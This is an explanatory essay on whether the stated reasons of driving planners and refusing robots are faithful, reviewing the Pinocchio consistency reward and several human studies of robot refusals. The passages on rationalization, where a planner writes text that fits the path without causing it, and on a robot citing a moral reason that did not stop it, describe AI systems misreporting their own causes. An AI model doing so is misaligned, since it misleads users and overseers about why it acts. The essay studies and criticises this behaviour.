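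The fifth check closes a loophole. If the justification is that the car must stop for a cyclist and the manoeuvre is "yield", a path that merely slows down might pass the fourth check, but it fails the fifth. (For the second check, the instructions to the AI judge compare the justification with the image, not with the written scene.)

A text is consistent only if it passes all five checks. With a perfect judge, a faithful planner always passes them, because each part comes only from the one before. Each part therefore fits its predecessor, and any information that reaches the path has passed through the text in between. This proof depends on the assumption that a part fits whatever produced it. The assumption fails for a planner that turns left whenever it writes "turn right", which would satisfy the equation but fail the fourth check.

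Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a network that computes its path without using the text can still pass all five checks.

### Training with Pinocchio

To turn the checks into a reward, Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that a text passes each check. Of the 40,000 training examples, a quarter were annotations of human driving, a quarter were the planner's own output, and the rest contained deliberate errors, either a part swapped in from another scene or a contradiction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also labelled all the examples. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority's among four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent cases equal weight, was 87% overall.

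The planner then practised on about 100,000 driving scenes. It produced 16 answers for each, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

$$r=-\text{path error}+\sum_{e=1}^{5}\log P_e+\text{format}$$

where $P_e$ is Pinocchio's probability for check *e*, and the last term penalizes badly formatted answers. The logarithm makes one clear contradiction expensive. Four checks at 0.9 and one at 0.1 add up to −2.72, whereas five checks at 0.7 add up to −1.78.

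The training scenes came from the United States. These are the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge of consistency:

| Reward | Average path error | Passes all five checks | Scene matches image | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
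| Text swaps | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| General model as judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent text, and its paths were only about 15 cm less accurate than those of the planner trained on path error alone. Its lead over the general judge was modest, at 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 in the United States. That lead came from paths that fitted the text better, while the general judge, which could compare each answer with a reference text and path, kept the scene description more accurate.

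The comparison is weaker because Gemini wrote the texts the planner first learned from, labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final results. The planner may partly have learned to write text that Gemini grades well. Human annotators agreed with Gemini, but they graded texts collected before the reinforcement learning, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

### Sixty-six edited scenes

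Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the text and the path respond together when the scene changes. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini paint one hazard into each, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's output before and after the edit. The last column counts scenes in which the text and the path fitted both each other and the hazard:

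| Planner | Text responded properly | Path responded properly | Both, consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| General model as judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path error only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but this is five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

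The other two columns make the result look weaker still. The Pinocchio planner responded properly to the hazard in its text in 12 scenes and in its path in 21. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to be proper in about four scenes, and the judge found five. In at least nine scenes, the planner responded properly in its path but not in its text, so a passenger would have felt the car brake or swerve without reading an adequate reason.

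None of the planners were trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as a rough indication of robustness rather than a measure of driving skill.

### The risk of better rationalization

A planner can earn Pinocchio's reward either by letting the text determine the path or by working out the path from the camera images and getting better at writing text that fits. Both earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to learn because the planner can already work out a path from the images. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a fully consistent text may be a rationalization of this kind.

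If the planner learns this, the training could leave its users worse off. When a car outputs "slowing down" while it speeds up, its passenger at least has a reason to distrust the text. Training against a critic removes such visible contradictions, even if the text still has no influence on the driving.

Foutter and colleagues answer the objection with edited scenes, which they call a direct test of causality. The test can expose explanations that stay the same when a cyclist is added. But a planner that rationalizes can see the cyclist too. It can brake because of the image, separately write that it is braking for a cyclist, and pass the test, so even a perfect score on the 66 scenes would not rule out rationalization.

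A better test would keep the image fixed, overwrite the text, and compare the planner's response before and after training. If Pinocchio's reward increases the text's effect on driving, an inserted "yield" should slow the trained planner more than the original one. Foutter and colleagues did not report this test. The evidence from *VLADriveBench* is mixed. ORION's text agreed well with its driving, although the meaning of the text had little effect on the driving, while the Alpamayo version trained to match its text did respond to inserted instructions.

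Their text-swap reward comes closer to the definition. It rewards the planner when its path is more probable given its own text than given text for a different manoeuvre. Consistency barely improved, from 43.4% when the reward used path error alone to 43.9%. But the consistency score doesn't measure whether the text influences the path, so the swap reward may have increased that influence without changing the score much.

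Refusals would make rationalization even harder to detect. A car's path can contradict its text in many ways, but a motionless robot is consistent with almost any reason for staying still, so its explanation would nearly always pass the fourth and fifth checks. Suppose the sponge robot stops because the kitchen is dark but writes "There is a hand in the sink." If there happens to be a hand in the sink, the sentence passes all five checks and training rewards it.

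## What do people need from a robot's refusal?

When a robot refuses a request, the person who made it can't see which check failed. She usually has only the robot's reply to help her decide whether to rephrase the request, help the robot or do the job herself. Researchers have run several experiments on what such a reply should contain. Most of the experiments measured what people liked or trusted, and only a few measured whether people understood what had stopped the robot.

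### Requests that are both wrong and impossible

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked 97 people which reason a robot should give when it has two good reasons to refuse. Participants watched videos of a small Nao robot standing between two actors, one of them asleep. The other actor told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose the best of four replies to each.

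| Reply | Content | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "I cannot do that." | 20 |
| Norm only | It would be wrong | 132 |
| Incapacity only | The robot's chance of failing would be 10%, 50% or 100%, depending on the request | 13 |
| Both | It would be wrong, plus the same chance of failing | 126 |

People wanted the refusal to mention the norm in 89% of cases and the robot's incapacity in 48%. Neither the harm nor the difficulty of the request made much difference. Even when the robot estimated a 100% chance of failure, 50 of the 97 people chose a reply that didn't mention it. One participant objected that the robot's throwing ability shouldn't decide whether it throws liquid on people. Another wanted to be told that the robot throws badly, because someone might ask it to throw something away.

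The experiment probably underestimates the value of mentioning incapacity. The researchers had told participants beforehand that throwing would be "nearly impossible" for this robot, so hearing this in a refusal taught them nothing. Participants also rated every kind of request as wrong, even with an empty cup (4.7 out of 7), so the results may not apply to trivial offences.

The researchers staged the refusals, so none of the replies was faithful. In a real robot, the faithful reply would depend on the software. Briggs and Scheutz's robot checks its rules before acting, so "It would be wrong" would be faithful if a rule had blocked the coffee request. A robot with no such rule might refuse only because it predicted that it would miss, and then the same reply would be unfaithful.

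Hanson and colleagues point out that giving a single reason can mislead people. If the robot cites only the norm, they may infer that it could carry out the request and would if the norm allowed it. If it cites only its incapacity, they may infer that it has no objection to the request.

They also describe a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips of robots in moral dilemmas. Justifications that cited norms preserved trust and reduced blame, while correct causal explanations did not. A developer who wants people to trust a robot therefore has a reason to make it cite norms, even when something else caused the refusal.

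### Refusals that raise trust

Refusing an order doesn't necessarily make people trust a robot less. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) had 55 volunteers from two US naval centres read about two warehouse robots. A worker told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot replied "Okay" and did it. The other refused and explained that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations. On a trustworthiness scale from 0 to 5, the robot that refused averaged 3.75 and the obedient one 2.84. The robot that refused also scored better on three longer questionnaires. People rated it slightly less predictable, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

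Only the robot that refused gave a reason, so we can't tell how much of the extra trust came from the refusal and how much from the explanation. On one questionnaire, that robot's biggest advantage was for providing appropriate information, which suggests that the explanation helped. Testing a third robot that refused without giving a reason would separate the two effects. The refusal was also clearly right, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that unwarranted refusals might lower trust.

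A robot can also suggest what to do instead. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) propose in *Beyond Justification* that adding "constructive elaborations" to a refusal may make a robot seem more trustworthy. The warehouse robot might add, "I can put it on the other side of the stack." This offer would also make the stated reason easier to check, because if the robot then refused the new location too, something other than the exit must be stopping it.

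Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that the "face threat" in a refusal, roughly how much it embarrasses the person who asked, should be proportional to the severity of the violation. Developers can adjust how bluntly the robot speaks without making the explanation less faithful, because "Sorry, that would block the exit" and "No, that would block the exit" give the same cause.

### Warning people before the robot fails

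*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given after a robot's failure with warnings given before one. In the study, 186 people watched videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. In some videos, the robot only reported that it could not complete the task. In others, it named the step that had failed, for example "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." In the rest, it used assumption checkers like those of Cao and colleagues to detect the problem early, and explained why it would not be able to continue. These warnings are the closest of the three to a refusal, because the robot stopped before attempting the step.

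The first three rows show how many people identified the cause of the problem:

| | Failure reported without a reason | Explanation after the failure | Warning in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Average trust, out of 7 | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |

The warnings did best, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred them. However, the experiment doesn't show that they did best because they came earlier. The warnings included a cause, such as the tray being too far away, while the later explanations included only the step that had failed. To isolate timing, the researchers would need to test a robot that gave the same cause after failing.

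The empty bin shows how a true explanation can mislead. When the robot gave no reason, only 5% of people wrongly thought that the bin contained screws that the robot had failed to detect. When it correctly named the step that had failed, saying it was "not able to detect screw", 52% thought so. Someone who believed this might clean the camera instead of refilling the bin. "I searched the whole bin and found no screws" would be clearer, if the robot had done so.

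### How much to say

People seem to prefer a few relevant facts to a full account. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did surprising things, such as opening the dishwasher when asked to clear cups from the table. On a scale from 1 to 5, explanations that gave the key facts behind the action scored 4.38 for usefulness. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and explanations that gave only its overall goal scored 1.59. The more an action surprised people, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Refusals often surprise people too, although this study did not include any.

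An explanation can be shorter when it answers a contrastive question, which asks why the robot did one thing instead of another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) develops a method for answering such questions about software that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In the paper's example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The method shortens the answer only by removing true factors that don't bear on the comparison.

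Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. After he excluded inattentive and inconsistent participants, 104 remained, divided into three groups. Median trust, on a five-point scale, was:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Full | 3.00 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.00 |
| Contrastive | 3.50 | 3.67 |

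(The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in both orders.)

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more or less trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared the robot's action with tossing the pancake, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had tossing in mind. This should be less of a problem for refusals, because the person nearly always wants to know why the robot didn't do what she asked.

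### Trust, understanding and performance

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. It chose each action by combining a symbolic planner with a haptic model. The planner computed which sequence of actions, such as push, twist and pull, was likely to open the bottle. The haptic model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

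The researchers divided 150 people into five groups and showed them one successful attempt and one failure. Four of the groups also saw an explanation. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle, then predicted its actions in a new video without an explanation. The table shows which groups scored significantly higher than the group without an explanation:

| Explanation | More trust | Better predictions |
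|---|---|---|
| Live display of the planner and the forces | Yes | Yes |
| Live display of the planner | Yes | Yes |
| Live display of the forces | No | No |
| Written summary at the end | No | Yes |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that foster the most trust aren't necessarily those that contribute most to performance, but their results support only a modest version of this claim. People trusted the robot most when they saw the combined display, and nearly as much when they saw the planner display. Over 31 attempts to open each of five bottles, the planner and the haptic model performed about equally well on their own, and the robot did best when it used both. The haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the most complex lock, but showing people the forces did not significantly raise their trust.

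The planner display left out part of what determined the robot's actions, yet it produced about as much trust as the combined display. The written summary helped people predict the robot's behavior but didn't make them trust it more. A trust rating is therefore a poor measure of both faithfulness and understanding.

Ratings from a single session may also not last. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that explanations affected people's trust at first, but the difference disappeared after several trials. The researchers also had people do a second task while supervising the robot, and detected changes in trust that the people's survey answers did not show.

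### Choosing among true causes

A complete explanation of a refusal would be far too long. The sponge robot stayed still because of three scores and a cut-off, because its owner said "sponge", and because someone once bought a bath sponge. Every useful explanation leaves out some causes, but it can still be faithful if each reason it gives contributed to the refusal. Experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Winikoff suggest that people benefit from this kind of selection.

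A robot should normally explain a refusal by naming the causes its listener can do something about, such as an unclear word they could replace, rather than a cut-off they can't change. If two checks failed and either alone would have stopped the robot, it should name both.

A manufacturer could abuse this freedom. Suppose a robot refuses because the request was vague and its microphone missed a word. "Your request was unclear" is true, but it puts all the blame on the owner. If the robot always left out its own faults, she would never learn that the microphone needed repair. A tester could check for this by comparing the causes in the robot's log with the causes it reports over many refusals.

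### Why a better reason can't replace the real one

Giving only some of the real causes of a refusal is different from giving a reason that played no part in it. Hanson and colleagues give an example where such a substitution is tempting. Alice asks a robot, Pepper, to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess the password to his computer. Stealing the backpack would be wrong, and Pepper's arms are too weak to carry it.

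Suppose Pepper has no rule against theft and stops only because the backpack is too heavy. There is a reasonable case for having it reply, "It would be wrong to help you break into Bob's laptop," because this is true and Alice ought to hear it. If Pepper mentions only its weak arms, she may think the theft would otherwise be acceptable. Hanson and colleagues worry that robots can weaken people's norms in this way, and their participants almost never chose the reply that mentioned only the robot's inability to help.

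The moral reply wrongly implies that Pepper has a safeguard against theft. If Alice takes the laptop out of the backpack and asks for the laptop alone, Pepper will bring it to her. Bob, who overheard the first refusal, might have left his laptop in the room because he thought Pepper wouldn't help a thief. An engineer who read the reply might also conclude that Pepper didn't need a rule against theft.

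Pepper can teach the lesson without misstating why it refused by saying, "I can't carry the backpack because it is too heavy. It would also be wrong to break into Bob's laptop." Pepper should use "because" only for the reason that stopped it. Even this reply could suggest that Pepper has a rule against theft, so its owner should be able to find out that it doesn't.

A faithful answer may also help someone get around a refusal that should stand. If Alice learns that weight was the only obstacle, she knows what to try next. Pepper could just tell her "I won't do that" and record the cause where its owner can read it. This leaves Alice uninformed, but a false reason would mislead her and everyone else who relies on it.

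### Would anyone notice?

Alice cannot tell from Pepper's reply that the reason is false. She would have to ask for something lighter and see what happens. The experiments by Hanson, LeMasurier, Wang, Winikoff and Edmonds and their colleagues did not test whether people can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Research on language models gives some reason for concern. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), adding an explanation to a model's suggested headline raised people's reported trust when they could compare several responses.

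A test could compare two robots that refuse the same requests for the same causes. One would take its explanations from its log, and the other from a language model that sees only the camera image and the request. Participants would judge which robot was giving its real reasons, then change the scenes and judge again. They would probably do little better than guessing at first, since both robots' reasons would fit the scene. The second round would show whether people can detect the false reasons through ordinary use.

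### Wording the sponge refusal

The sponge robot refused because none of its three readings of the request (the dish sponge, the bath sponge and the sponge cake) reached 0.80. Here are four replies it could give:

| Reply | Is it faithful? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no sponge on the counter." | No | The owner puts one there, and the robot still refuses |
| "My best reading scored 0.45, and I need 0.80." | Yes | She doesn't know what to change |
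| "Do you mean the dish sponge or the bath sponge?" | Only partly | She can answer, but may think that the bath sponge was the whole problem |
| "I don't know whether you mean the dish sponge, the bath sponge or the sponge cake. Which one?" | Yes | She names one, and the robot sets off |

The third reply is incomplete because it doesn't mention the cake. Even without the bath sponge, the dish sponge would have scored too low. Mentioning the cake makes the explanation accurate and adds only a few words. The robot can leave out the numbers unless the owner asks for them.

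The owner can also test the last reply. If the owner answers "the dish sponge" and the score rises above 0.80, the robot should set off. If the score stays low, perhaps because the kitchen is dark, the choice of sponge was not the whole problem and the robot needs to give another reason.

The owner would also want to know that the robot estimates only a 12% chance of picking up the submerged dish sponge. The robot can add this as a warning, though not as a reason for the refusal: "If you want the dish sponge, I will probably fail to pick it up." The owner can then drain the sink before she answers, or get the sponge herself.
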